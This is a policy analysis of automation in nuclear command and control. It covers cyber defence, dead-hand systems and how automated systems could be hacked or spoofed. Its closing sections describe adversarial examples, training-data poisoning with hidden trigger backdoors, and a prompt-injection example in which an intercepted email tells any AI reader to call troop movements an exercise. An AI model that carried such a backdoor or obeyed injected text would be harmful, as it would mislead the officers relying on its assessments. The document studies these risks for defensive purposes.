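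Officials have not disclosed which NC3 networks use such software or what it may do without permission. Adoption may be slow. In August 2026 Admiral Correll, the head of Strategic Command, said the United States was "not where we need to be yet" in using new technologies, according to GovCIO Media's *Stratcom Commander*.

Anomaly detection is the usual way to look for an intruder whose tools nobody has seen before. Older security software compares files and traffic with a list of known attacks, so it misses new ones. An anomaly detector learns from past records which machines normally exchange data, at what times, in what amounts and under whose account. It scores each new event by how unusual it is and raises an alarm when the score passes a chosen threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more intruders but also flags more innocent people who are doing something unusual.

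NC3 should suit this method better than an office network does, because much of its traffic is regular. Launch control centres, for example, query their missiles in a fixed order, and a detector could learn that pattern quickly. But traffic changes in a crisis, when crews go on alert, aircraft disperse, and commanders use links that have been quiet for months. A detector trained in peacetime could therefore raise the most false alarms when officers have the least time to check them.

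Automated search for flaws happens before any attack. A model reads a program's code, suggests where it might fail, and tries to build a working exploit on a test copy to confirm the flaw is real. Engineers then decide what to repair. Epoch thinks Mythos Preview may have helped most with the confirming step, since fewer false reports mean less checking by people. eWeek's *NSA Tests Anthropic’s Mythos Model on Microsoft Security Flaws* reports that the NSA has been using the model to scan its own systems.

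Searching code for flaws looks like the best use of AI in cyber defence for NC3. The Pentagon can search code that its enemies may never obtain, and the model needs no control over a working network. The main drawbacks are that someone has to repair every flaw it finds and recertify the code, and that the list of unrepaired flaws would be valuable to any spy.

Automatic isolation is the step that takes people out of the response. When an alarm passes a certain level of confidence, software disables the suspect account, disconnects the machine or closes the link before the intruder can spread. This is often sensible on an office network, where someone whose laptop is wrongly disconnected loses an hour. On NC3 the same mistake could lose a warning or an order, so it matters a great deal how often the alarms are right.

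### Ten thousand false alarms

Even a very accurate detector will be wrong most of the time if attacks are rare. Suppose that a network records 10 million events a day, such as logins, messages and file transfers, and that 10 of them are hostile. The detector catches 99 per cent of hostile events and wrongly flags only 0.1 per cent of the others. (The numbers are invented.)

- Real alarms: 10 × 0.99 = 9.9 a day.
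- False alarms: 9,999,990 × 0.001 = about 10,000 a day.
- Share of alarms that are real: 9.9 ÷ (9.9 + 10,000) = about 0.001, or one in a thousand.

If an analyst needs five minutes to check each alarm, a day's alarms take about 834 hours, the work of more than 100 people on eight-hour shifts. People cannot check all of this by hand, so the speed argument has a real basis. But software that acted on every alarm would disconnect something innocent 10,000 times a day to stop about ten hostile events.

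Catching more of the attacks would hardly raise the share of alarms that are real, because catching every one would add only 0.1 real alarms a day. For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall a thousandfold, to about one in a million.

A second check can achieve that if it makes different mistakes. Suppose another program with the same accuracy examines only the events that the first one flagged. It keeps 9.8 of the real alarms and about 10 of the false ones, so analysts have about 20 alarms a day, half of them real. Dual phenomenology, in which radar checks a satellite's warning, uses the same reasoning and also depends on the two checks making different mistakes. If both programs learned from the same records, an unusual but innocent maintenance job that triggers a false alarm in one will probably trigger one in the other, and the second check will remove far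 fewer false alarms.

The raw total also overstates the work somewhat, because one intruder usually causes several events. Software can group related alarms so that an analyst sees one incident instead of fifty separate alarms, but a patient attacker can spread his actions over months so that the software doesn't group them.

In the example, the first detector alone causes about 1,000 wrongful disconnections for each intrusion it stops, so automatic isolation is worthwhile only if leaving a real intruder in place is at least about 1,000 times as harmful as cutting off an uncompromised machine. That may well be true of a clerk's laptop, but it's much harder to believe of a link that carries missile warnings, especially in the few minutes when a president might need it.

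### When the defence cuts the link

Automatic isolation gives an attacker a new way to block an order, because he can make the defence disable a link. A stranger can similarly lock someone out of an account by repeatedly entering the wrong password.

An intruder who reached one machine on the network that joins a squadron's five launch control centres could not forge a launch order without the codes. He could, however, send harmless traffic that resembles a known attack and appears to come from the other centres. The defensive software would classify those centres as infected and disconnect them. The crews would lose contact with up to 50 missiles, as happened in Wyoming in 2010, and the intruder could choose when.

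Redundancy offers less protection here than it does against ordinary attacks. If the same defensive software guards every route an order can take, fooling it once may close them all at the same time, in a common-mode failure. The software could also fail without an attack. In July 2024, a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate.

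The benefit of cutting a compromised link also depends on what the link carries. Codes already make launch orders very hard to forge, so an intruder on a link that carries them can mainly block them, and cutting the link blocks them too. Cutting it still helps if that stops the intruder from spreading to other routes. On a link that carries warning data, an intruder might make false missiles appear, and losing the feed may be safer than showing false data. But cutting the feed would also help an attacker who wants to hide a real launch. Continuing to show the data but marking it as suspect would give officers more information than cutting the feed.

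The Wyoming crews used isolation well to end the 2010 outage. They knew what else was going on and which centres they could spare. Software might be allowed to disconnect a maintenance laptop or a planner's workstation without human approval, but never the last working route to a missile or submarine. A fast intruder on one of those routes would then have more time to act while a person decides.

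Another approach is to expect intruders and keep operating despite them. The Small Wars Journal (2026) argues that as models find flaws faster, armed forces will be less able to count on fixing every weakness in time and will have to keep operating with intruders inside their networks. Rudd similarly wants systems that can "function even under attack". This approach suits NC3 fairly well because its designers already planned for some links to fail.

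### How far the argument reaches, and what access it requires

The speed of hacking supports level 2 automation, with limits on what the software may disconnect. An intruder may move through a network in seconds, and stopping him requires no judgement about whether to fire. That speed does not support AI assessment of missile warnings, AI recommendations to the president or automatic launch, because a missile's flight time sets the deadline for those decisions and AI hacking does not shorten it.

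Automated cyber defence can still influence commanders' decisions. Officers need to know if hackers might have altered the warning data, and a detector's alarm is one way to tell them. But they could mistake a false alarm for the start of an attack. Gartzke and Lindsay warned that a government may launch early if it wrongly believes it has been hacked. An intrusion alarm that reaches senior commanders should therefore come with a person's assessment and some indication of how often such alarms are wrong.

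What access a defending AI needs depends on which of these jobs it does. To search for flaws, it needs the source code and a test copy of the system. To detect anomalies, it needs to read traffic from across the network, but it doesn't need to send anything back. Engineers can enforce that with a data diode, hardware that lets data flow in only one direction. A stolen or corrupted detector could then still mislead its operators or reveal what it had seen, but it could not change an order.

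Automatic isolation requires far more, because the software must be able to disable accounts, stop programs and close links on many machines. An intruder who took control of it would have those powers too. Sutton told Congress that AI models are open to compromise "at every point in their supply chains", from the training data to the final installation. She also proposed automating cyber work in "lower risk areas" first, and control over nuclear links doesn't seem to be one. Few people can judge that risk well. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* points out that the builders of advanced models generally do not understand nuclear operations, and many nuclear operators do not understand the models.

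A defence that relies on an AI company's servers could also lose its model overnight. In June 2026 Anthropic switched off its newest models for every customer to comply with a government directive that barred foreign nationals from using them, the Associated Press reports. An isolated network could not reach a company's servers anyway, so the military would have to run its own copy of a model inside the network. Each update to that copy would have to cross the air gap by one of the routes an attacker would use.

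## Does the fear of being cut off justify automatic retaliation?

Automated cyber defence is meant to keep orders flowing. If that fails and leaders cannot order retaliation themselves, a dead hand starts or enables it. The Soviet Union built the best-known example, Perimeter, and Russia appears to still use it. The Americans Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin have argued since 2019 that the United States may need one too, partly run by AI. Their case is mostly about speed. Fear of hacking supports a different argument for automation, which depends on what submarines and surviving commanders could do without orders from Washington.

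### How Perimeter works

Strictly, Perimeter is a radio system, but people often use the name for the whole Soviet arrangement for retaliating after a decapitation attack. Pavel Podvig, a researcher who runs a blog on Russian nuclear forces, has written the most careful public accounts. The sequence below combines Podvig's *Is the Dead Hand back?* (2026) with *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, a chapter in an earlier book he edited.

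1. Activation. The supreme commander issues a "preliminary command", which connects the links that carry launch orders. Around the same time he authorises command posts to retaliate later without him. Normally he would do this only after the warning system had detected missiles, but he could do it earlier in a crisis.
2. Loss of contact. Equipment at the command post confirms that it can no longer reach the supreme commander.
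3. Detonations. Sensors register seismic shocks or other effects of nuclear explosions on national territory.
4. The crew. If all these conditions hold, officers at a surviving command post can issue a launch order using their own codes.
5. Command rockets. Missiles with radio transmitters take off and broadcast the order for 20 to 50 minutes as they fly over the missile fields. Silo missiles that receive it can launch without any action by their own crews.

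*A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) summarises interviews with former Soviet officers, who also described a waiting period of about 15 minutes to an hour in which Moscow could still order a halt.

The Soviet Union rehearsed much of this on 13 November 1984. According to Blair (1993), in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, the general staff sent the activating message from a simulated war room in Leningrad to a radio station in the Moscow military district. The station sent a launch order to a command rocket at the Kapustin Yar test site. The rocket took off and relayed the order to an ordinary missile in Kazakhstan, which flew to a test range in Kamchatka. American intelligence tracked the two launches, which were 40 minutes apart and looked like a routine test.

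Perimeter was probably meant to reassure Soviet leaders more than to deter American ones. In ABC News' *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?*, David Hoffman, who wrote a history of the system, said it relieved the pressure on ageing leaders. A leader who trusted it could wait to see whether an ambiguous warning was real, knowing that retaliation would follow if he died. This would also explain why the Soviet Union kept it secret, since a secret system cannot deter anybody.

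### How automatic was it?

Blair said everything after activation was "totally automated", apart from a small team that carried out mechanical procedures. He had interviewed Russians who designed and operated the system, and American officials corroborated key details.

Podvig's blog, Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2006), published a Soviet document that counts against the claim that the Soviet Union had fully automated retaliation. In it, Oleg Belyakov, who headed the Communist Party's department for military industry, complained in 1985 that a proposal for a "fully automated retaliatory strike system" had not received enough attention. Under the proposal, leaders would have switched the system on in a crisis and told the enemy. Belyakov is unlikely to have asked for such a system if the country already had one.

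Perimeter's designers originally planned for the command rockets to launch by themselves if someone had activated the system and no order to stop arrived in time. The chapter in Podvig's book reports that the Soviet Union rejected this feature, partly because people might not have been able to stop the process once it began.

Former Soviet officials also contradict one another. Horowitz and colleagues cite some who said the Soviet Union had investigated, and possibly developed, a dead hand but never put it into service. These officials may have meant only the fully automatic version.

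Most accounts therefore include people in the bunker but not necessarily at the silos. How much the people in the bunker would really decide remains in dispute. *Strangelove redux* (Field, 2019) describes a crew of three officers. Hoffman called such officers a "human firewall", but acknowledged that others expected them to follow their training without hesitation. Podvig thinks that if the rule is to launch when a red light comes on, it hardly matters whether an officer turns the key or the light's circuit launches the missiles.

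He worries more about the first step, when computers assess the warning data and leaders decide whether to activate the system. People have caught an error at that stage. The command centre of the Soviet missile forces once sent a preliminary command by mistake, but only one missile division raised its readiness, because the others realised that something was wrong.

### The upgrade in the Urals

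In September 2026, Danwatch's *Military documents reveal how Russia has reactivated a top-secret doomsday system* described a large building project at Object 1335, a command bunker inside a mountain in the Urals. The Danish investigative outlet had collected Russian military procurement records, which showed that between 2018 and 2024 the defence ministry bought more than 600 kilometres of electric cable for the site, and enough steel for three Eiffel Towers.

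Podvig accepts that Russia upgraded the bunker but rejects the word "reactivated". He points to a poster, found by another news organisation, that gives the bunker's history and indicates that it never closed. Viktor Khalin, a retired major general who took part in the upgrade, wrote that the system could now work in both "automated" and "automatic" mode. Podvig replies that the system could already do this in the 1980s, although the Soviet Union did not use the automatic mode. He went further in 2006, writing that Perimeter had no automatic response.

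Analysts also disagree about Russia's motives. Yesina (2026), writing in the Russian government newspaper Rossiyskaya Gazeta, quotes the American researcher Jeffrey Lewis, who thinks Russia is worried about growing American capabilities. A lecturer at Norway's military academy mentions the American use of bunker-busting bombs in Iran. Podvig considers the work a normal improvement to an essential command post. None of these explanations depends on hacking. The purchases show that Russia strengthened the bunker, but they don't show that it changed its rules for launching.

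### What Lowther and McGiffin propose

Lowther and McGiffin (2019), in *America Needs a "Dead Hand"*, argue that new Russian and Chinese weapons may soon leave a president too little time to respond to an attack. They set out four ways to deal with this:

- Robust second strike. The United States would build forces that could absorb a surprise attack, for example by putting land-based missiles on roads and railways instead of in silos.
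- Pre-emption. It would gather better intelligence on enemy preparations and strike first if an attack seemed imminent.
- Equivalent danger. It would place weapons near its adversaries' borders or coasts, so that they also lost decision time and had a reason to negotiate.
- Automation. An AI-based system would detect an attack, choose among responses that the president had already approved, and direct the forces.

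At present, the president decides how to respond after the warning system detects an attack. Under the fourth option, automation, the president would make those decisions in peacetime, and the system would carry one out if it detected a matching attack.

Lowther and McGiffin (2024), in *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*, explain how this could work. A newly elected president would study a range of possible first strikes with advisers and choose a response to each. The authors think this would be an improvement in itself, because presidents do not take part in the regular nuclear exercises and would otherwise face the decision for the first time during an attack. The system could then run in two modes:

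- In manual mode, AI would process warning data faster and show the president the response closest to the one chosen earlier. The president would still decide.
- In automatic mode, the system would detect incoming weapons, find the closest match among the president's choices, and authorise the response itself. The president could switch to this mode during a crisis and tell the enemy.

Lowther and McGiffin say their design avoids giving AI decision-making authority. They oppose using a general AI that could reason about anything, and would limit machine learning to narrow tasks such as interpreting infrared signals. In manual mode, AI would assess warnings and make recommendations. But in automatic mode, software would have to judge whether an attack was under way and, because no list of scenarios can cover every attack, which scenario it most resembled. The missiles would launch automatically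 on that judgement.

The automatic mode also differs from Perimeter in its timing. Perimeter waits for nuclear explosions, so a false warning should not be enough to set it off. The American system would respond while the missiles were still in the air, so it would lose the main benefit of the Soviet design, which was that it let leaders wait. In 2024, Lowther and McGiffin described Perimeter as launching after loss of contact alone, without mentioning the detonation sensors that appear in most other accounts.

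### Time, not hacking, carries their argument

The 2019 article is mostly about weapons that arrive quickly or are hard to detect. Lowther and McGiffin quote an engineer who says a hypersonic cruise missile might strike six minutes after launch. They also discuss stealthy cruise missiles that fly low and take indirect routes to avoid radar.

Cyberattack is a small part of that article. Lowther and McGiffin mention it alongside nuclear blast and electromagnetic pulse as a cause of degraded communications. They also quote the researcher Vincent Boulanin, who lists protection against cyberattack among several possible uses of machine learning. The closest they come to the subject in their 2024 article is a remark that Strategic Command is trying to replace old systems with ones "not susceptible to adversary interference".

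In October, Lowther (2019) responded to the mostly hostile reaction to the first article in *The Big and Urgent Task of Revitalizing Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications*. He wrote that the first article's fundamental premise was "attack time compression", and listed cyber operations as one of several threats to the survival of NC3. He described AI as only one of four alternatives that he and McGiffin had offered to draw attention to a neglected problem. He wrote that the choice would come over the next decade, and only after several technologies had matured. By 2024 he and McGiffin were more definite, writing that America needed a dead hand "more than ever".

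### The critics and the authors' answers

In *Whither Skynet?*, O'Brien (2019) argues that Russia's new weapons don't change the situation much. Over a long distance, the Avangard glide vehicle is slower than an ordinary intercontinental missile, so it leaves more time to respond, although its target is harder to predict. The Poseidon nuclear torpedo could hit a port but could not reach Strategic Command in Nebraska. Submarines could fire cruise missiles at Washington with little warning, but that was already true in the Cold War.

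O'Brien's argument is strongest against the glide vehicle. A missile launched from just off the American coast could still leave a president only minutes to respond, though that danger is old.

O'Brien also doubts that software would make good use of the time it saved. An enemy could mislead sensors before a war and attack them once it began, and he sees no sign that a computer would cope better than a person. He would use automation earlier, to help analysts connect pieces of intelligence. In 1962 the CIA had photographs of the Soviet ship Aleksandrovsk at a nuclear storage port and later in Cuba. Its analysts connected the photographs only in January 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis ended.

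Michael Horowitz, a political scientist, made a different objection. He told Field that a country with a secure second strike can absorb some loss of warning time because it can retaliate after the attack. Lowther and McGiffin reply that relying on a second strike means accepting a first, with many American deaths and perhaps the loss of the country's leaders. But automatic launch would not prevent those deaths, because American missiles cannot stop warheads already on their way. It might save the silo missiles and might destroy some enemy weapons not yet fired.

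Lowther answered his critics in general terms. He disagreed that the new weapons posed no substantial threat, but he did not address the point about Avangard's speed. He argued that AI's current limits might not last, and that people also make mistakes under stress. In his view, safety comes from several layers of protection, none of which has to be perfect. The 2024 proposal follows this idea by requiring several different algorithms to agree on each assessment.

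### A stronger argument from cyberattack

Fear of being cut off supports a different argument, which Lowther and McGiffin do not make in full:

1. An attack that included hacking could cut American leaders off from their nuclear forces.
2. The surviving forces could not then receive an order to fire.
3. Adversaries would know this and might be tempted to attack.
4. Only automatic retaliation would make the American response certain again.

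A cyberattack could cut leaders off from their nuclear forces, but a hack alone would probably cause only a temporary loss of contact, like the one in Wyoming, when crews lost touch with their missiles for about 45 minutes. If nothing had exploded, the leaders would still be alive and have nothing to retaliate for, so they could wait for engineers to repair the links. The danger is much greater if a cyberattack is combined with a nuclear strike that kills the leaders or destroys the equipment.

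It is much less likely that the surviving forces would be left without orders. Submarines at sea would probably survive and could wait weeks for orders, so the attacker would have to block every link to them for all that time. Airborne command posts could also stand in for the ground network, but the aircraft would have to take off before missiles hit their bases. A flaw in radio equipment that every submarine carries could also affect the whole fleet at once.

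A surviving officer would also need the authority to give the order. The United States has dealt with this through pre-delegation. According to Blair, from the 1950s until at least the mid-1980s some commanders could order nuclear retaliation if they lost contact with national authorities and saw signs of nuclear explosions on American soil. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) likewise reports that presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan delegated launch authority in various circumstances. The current rules are secret.

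The conditions Blair describes are close to Perimeter's, and he called these arrangements the American version of the doomsday machine. In the American version, however, a commander makes the decision and may notice something the planners did not foresee. This also creates a greater risk of a mistaken or unauthorised launch.

Britain addresses the same problem with letters of last resort. Each prime minister writes instructions by hand, and each missile submarine carries a sealed copy in a safe. The captain opens the letter only if he concludes that the government has been destroyed. Outsiders do not know whether the letter orders retaliation, so an attacker cannot count on the captain to do nothing.

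O'Brien suggests that American submarines could carry such letters. A hacker cannot alter a paper letter in a safe, and the captain can open it without a message from the capital. False news from ashore could still mislead him. American crews would also need to carry everything required to fire, which brings the same risk as pre-delegation.

*Would adversaries be tempted?* An adversary would have to believe that it could block the orders and also that no submarine captain or surviving general would act without them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attacker would gain 100 if nobody retaliated and lose 10,000 if somebody did. If the chance of retaliation is p, attacking pays only when:

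100 × (1 − p) > 10,000 × p

This is true only if p is below about 1 per cent, which means the attacker must be about 99 per cent sure of preventing any retaliation. If the chance of retaliation is already 90 per cent, raising it to 100 per cent makes no difference to an attacker who calculates in this way.

Real leaders may be less careful. In the wargame that Schneider and colleagues ran, players tended to trust their own hack to work, and some teams that had one used nuclear weapons. This makes the third premise the hardest to dismiss, because an overconfident attacker could start a war even if the hack failed. But an attacker that confident might also believe it had disabled the automatic system.

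Automation can replace the person who gives a launch order, but the order still has to reach the missiles. If hackers have cut every communication link, a computer can't get the order through any more than a president could. The Soviet Union addressed this problem with command rockets, which can carry an order from either a person or a machine. The US Air Force developed a missile for the same purpose in the 1960s, so the United States could restore this kind of backup without automating any decision.

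An automatic system would not make retaliation certain either, since it could break down or misread sensor data. Its advantage over the other remedies is speed. A submarine that has lost contact does not need speed, because it can retaliate a day later. Silo missiles do need it to launch before enemy warheads arrive, but that is Lowther and McGiffin's concern about time, not the fear of being cut off. That fear is a good reason for the United States to have more ways to send an order and clear rules on who may give one, but a poor reason to let a machine decide whether to retaliate.

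### States with weaker forces

The argument is stronger for countries less sure of surviving a first strike. Horowitz and colleagues expect such states to be more willing to accept the risks of automation, because they have more to lose if a warning or an order arrives late. They also suggest that a government that fears its own generals might automate its nuclear forces so that a few trusted people could control them.

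Perimeter is the main example of a dead hand, and a single case cannot establish a general rule. The Soviet Union built it even though it had submarines and thousands of warheads, so how secure leaders feel may matter more in the decision to build one than how many weapons would actually survive.

China is the more current case. Horowitz and colleagues report that Chinese officials feared their warning systems would miss a stealthy surprise attack on their nuclear forces. This worried them more than false alarms, which were American officials' first concern. China was investing in AI to help commanders identify an attack and respond faster. The three researchers thought Chinese officials' enthusiasm for the technology might make them prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

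That account relies largely on research from 2018, and China's forces have changed since. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, estimate that China has roughly 600 warheads and is heading for around 1,500 by 2035. If insecurity drives automation, a larger arsenal should reduce the temptation to automate. Wanting to detect attacks sooner is also different from planning to launch automatically, and this research does not show that China plans to do so. Schwartz and Horowitz note that Washington and Beijing have informally agreed not to automate nuclear decisions.

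### Do automated threats frighten people more?

A government might also automate its nuclear weapons to make a threat more believable. Threatening nuclear war against another nuclear power is hard to take seriously because carrying out the threat would be suicidal. A computer would carry it out anyway, unless someone had programmed it to take that into account. Political scientists compare this to a game of chicken in which one driver throws out the steering wheel and can no longer swerve.

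In their 2025 paper, Schwartz and Horowitz tested the idea with three survey experiments in Britain. Respondents imagined that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030. They first read a vague warning from President Putin telling NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces there. They then read a threat to fire at least one nuclear weapon at Britain or other European countries if NATO did so. In some versions Putin controlled the launch, and in others an AI system would fire automatically when Russian sensors detected NATO missiles or aircraft.

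The first survey, in September 2023, had 800 members of the public. About half read the automated version, and they put the chance of Russian nuclear use about 12 percentage points higher than those who read that Putin would decide. They were also more reluctant to defy him. Of this group, 20 per cent strongly opposed using missiles or aircraft, compared with 10.9 per cent of the other group. Automation raised the perceived risk of an accidental launch by over 13 points.

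The automated version in that survey included a sentence saying that a computer would make the final decision, which may have exaggerated the effect. Schwartz and Horowitz removed that sentence for a second survey of about 1,060 people in February 2024. Respondents still found the automated threat more believable, but the difference in their willingness to defy it was no longer statistically significant.

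The third survey, in October 2024, had 117 members of Parliament, who read both explicit threats in random order. Their average answers were much closer together:

| Question to MPs | Vague warning | Nuclear threat, Putin decides | Nuclear threat, automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that Russia uses a nuclear weapon if NATO defies it | 34.3% | 38.5% | 39.1% |
| Opposition to defying Russia, on a 7-point scale | 2.5 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
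| Chance of accidental nuclear use | Not reported | 26.3% | 28.2% |

Automation did not significantly change the MPs' estimates of deliberate or accidental nuclear use. Yet the MPs were about 9 percentage points less likely to support defying Russia when the threat was automated. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have felt less sure of their estimates when a machine was involved, or may have thought backing down would be easier to explain to voters. The result could also be partly due to chance, because the sample was small and the average shift was only 0.18 points on the seven-point scale.

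These experiments concern an aggressor who uses a nuclear threat to keep what it has seized, but Lowther and McGiffin want to deter a nuclear attack on the United States. Most people would expect a country to retaliate after such an attack, so automation would add less to the threat's credibility. The surveys are therefore better evidence that an aggressor might be tempted to automate than that an American dead hand would prevent a first strike.

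Respondents also read that British and American intelligence had confirmed the automatic system was on. In their 2026 article, Schwartz and Horowitz acknowledge that a real government would struggle to prove this. It probably wouldn't show its enemy the source code, because the enemy might find a weakness in it. It would also have a reason to bluff, since a convincing lie would bring the same advantage without the risk of an accidental war. A president who switched on Lowther and McGiffin's automatic mode and announced it would take on that risk whether or not the enemy believed the announcement.

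## How could an automated system be hacked, spoofed or manipulated?

Critics of automation argue that a machine able to order retaliation would become a target. Today an outsider who wants to start a nuclear launch has to forge an order, and secret codes make that very hard. An automatic system would need to hold valid codes or be able to fire without them. An attacker would then only have to make it falsely report an attack, and it would issue a genuine launch order.

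A weaker form of the objection applies to AI that only assesses warnings or recommends responses. Hays sees possible benefits from AI in NC3 but warns that it gives attackers more targets, because they could alter inputs, corrupt training data or use deception. In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) expect military AI to have the same weaknesses as other AI. Most of the evidence for these weaknesses comes from language models and from software that recognises vehicles, people or road signs. No public experiment has attacked a model that assesses missile warnings.

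### Breaking into the software

The most direct way to manipulate an AI system is to hack the computer it runs on. A model consists of ordinary files, mainly a program and a long list of numbers that the program uses to turn an input into an answer. An intruder who can change those files, or rewrite the answer before anyone reads it, does not need to feed the model deceptive inputs.

*Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) finds that once an attacker has access to the network, ordinary hacking is often more practical than the mathematical attacks in the academic literature. It looks for weak points in the model, its data, the supporting software and the hardware.

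An attacker could compromise the software at any of the five levels of automation, including the fixed-rule processing that has run for decades. This would require the same access as an attack on any other part of NC3, for example through an insider, a supplier or an infected update. Using AI would probably mean more suppliers, because most models depend on specialised chips and on software written by many people.

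The damage an intruder could do depends on which system he breached. If he altered an AI assessment of a warning, officers could still compare it with other evidence, but taking over an automatic launch system would give him its power to send a valid launch order.

### False sensor data

An attacker can also spoof the system by feeding it false data that looks genuine, without altering its software. The attacker could create a physical signal for the sensor to detect, such as a heat source that resembles rocket exhaust, or insert fake readings into the link between the sensor and the computer.

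An attacker needs no network access to use a physical decoy, but a large missile's exhaust is so bright that a convincing decoy might have to be a real rocket. Inserting false readings requires access to a protected link or ground station.

A better algorithm does little to protect against convincingly forged sensor readings. If the readings match those of a real missile, a model that reports a missile has interpreted them correctly. Only someone who knew the political situation might have reason to doubt the report.

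Fixed-rule software is also vulnerable to false data. Horowitz and colleagues note that rule-based systems can be very reliable in predictable settings but often perform badly in situations their designers did not foresee. An attacker would try to create such a situation. False data therefore threatens fixed-rule processing and AI assessment directly, and it threatens AI recommendations and automatic launch indirectly, because both depend on the assessment.

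### Inputs designed to be misread

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered so that a machine-learning model misreads it. An image-recognition model scores each possible label and reports the one with the highest score. An attacker who has a copy of the model can calculate which small changes to an image will do most to lower the correct label's score and raise a wrong label's score. People may hardly notice the changes. Osahor and Nasrabadi (2021), in *Deep adversarial attack on target detection systems*, altered infrared images so that a neural network could not detect the target, though an expert could still recognise it.

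Much of the recent military research concerns synthetic aperture radar, which builds up an image of the ground as an aircraft or satellite passes over. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency had published radar images of ten types of vehicle, and *SRAW-Attack* (2026) used them to test eight recognition models. Three standard attacks that relied on full knowledge of the model succeeded on 70 to 73 per cent of the images on average. Rates for individual models ranged from 59 to 83 per cent.

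Those attacks altered the image files, so in practice they would require access to the computer. Lemeire, Law and colleagues (2025), in *SAIPAS*, simulated an attack that doesn't. They placed virtual metal reflectors on and around each vehicle, so that the radar itself would record a misleading picture. Their main model had correctly identified 99.6 per cent of ordinary test images. With reflectors in place, it misidentified the following shares of the images it had previously got right:

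| Reflectors | Share misidentified |
|---|---|
| Four, placed at random | 7.4% |
| Three, in positions chosen by a search program | 40.7% |
| Four, in positions chosen by a search program | 69.1% |
| Eight, in positions chosen by a search program | 82.2% |

The gap between random and chosen positions shows that clutter alone does not explain the errors, and that the search had found weaknesses in the model.

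An attacker may not have a copy of the model, so Lemeire and colleagues also tested whether reflectors designed to fool one model would fool others. Those designed for their main model fooled one other model 76.9 per cent of the time, more often than they fooled the main model itself. Reflectors designed for the other models often worked less well against a different model. The researchers acknowledge that nobody has physically demonstrated an attack of this kind on radar. The reflectors must also be placed exactly, and someone would have to adjust them if the vehicle moved.

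Researchers have tried infrared attacks outside simulation. *Unleashing the Representational Power of Fourier Shapes for Attacking Infrared Object Detection* (2026) reports physical tests of patches that hide people from infrared detectors. In *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain*, Zimmer, Lachnit and colleagues (2025) used an ordinary infrared flashlight and a transparent film to project patterns onto traffic signs. They could choose which wrong sign the recognition software reported, which is usually harder than just causing an error.

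These results are hard to apply to missile warning. A warning satellite watches from very far away for a bright, moving source of heat, which gives an attacker less detail to alter than a close-up picture of a vehicle does. Hiding a launch would probably also be easier than inventing one, because a country controls how its own missile looks and flies, but to cause a false alarm it would first need something for the satellite to detect.

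Hiding objects can be difficult too. *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues, 2022), a study for the American research organisation RAND, found many such attacks infeasible against military AI because the attacker would need too much knowledge and impractical kinds of access. The radar simulations support the point about knowledge, since they assume the attacker has good information about the radar.

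Adversarial examples mainly threaten AI systems that assess warnings, and any launch system that relies on those assessments. They could also help an intruder get past a machine-learning detector in automated cyber defence. To use them, an attacker needs the model or a similar one to practise on, and some control over what the sensor or detector records.

### Corrupted training data

In data poisoning, an attacker changes the examples a model learns from, before anyone uses the model. The attacker may add a backdoor, a hidden rule that makes the model misbehave only when a particular trigger appears. Ordinary tests can easily miss one because the testers do not know the trigger.

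In October 2025, researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities published the largest data-poisoning experiment on language models, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training data. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, a trigger phrase and then gibberish, so that a model would learn to produce gibberish after the trigger.

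One hundred poisoned documents did not work, but 250 worked at every model size, even though the largest models had learned from more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

Earlier work assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1 per cent. For the 13-billion-parameter model, that share would be about 155,000 documents of the length used in the experiment. The 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of that model's training data.

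Souly and colleagues found a similar pattern in fine-tuning, the later stage when developers train an existing model for a particular purpose. They taught a model to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed the number of poisoned examples needed. The model still behaved normally without the trigger.

The experiment does not show how dangerous such backdoors would be in practice. Producing gibberish is a simple task, and a backdoor that subtly changed a threat assessment might need more examples. The researchers did not test whether their backdoors would survive the full safety training that companies give their models. In a separate test, further training on clean data gradually weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German.

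Image models can have backdoors too. The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) describes attacks that make a detector miss objects when the trigger is present. *Backdoor Attacks for Remote Sensing Data with Wavelet Transform* (2022) applies backdoor attacks to images of the Earth taken from above. Neither paper concerns missile warning.

A warning model would probably learn from classified records instead of the public web. Lowther and McGiffin suggest training algorithms on the "abundant data" that the current warning system collects. Anyone trying to poison the data would therefore need access to those records or to the people who label them. Altered records would also be easier to notice if there were 250 of them among a few thousand launches than if there were 250 altered documents among billions of words.

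No sensor has ever recorded a large nuclear attack, so engineers would have to simulate some of the training examples. Someone with access to the simulator could corrupt those. An adversary could also influence the real records without hacking anything, because they include its own missile tests. It could in principle give its test missiles a feature that its wartime missiles lack, hoping the model would come to rely on it.

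Poisoning threatens any level that uses machine learning, including automated cyber defence. The attacker needs access only during training, which may happen years before a crisis, at a company with no other role in nuclear command.

### Misleading text

Language models could help summarise intelligence, but they may treat text in a document as an instruction, which allows an attack called prompt injection. For example, an adversary who expects the United States to intercept an email could include a line telling any AI model that reads it to describe the adversary's troop movements as an exercise.

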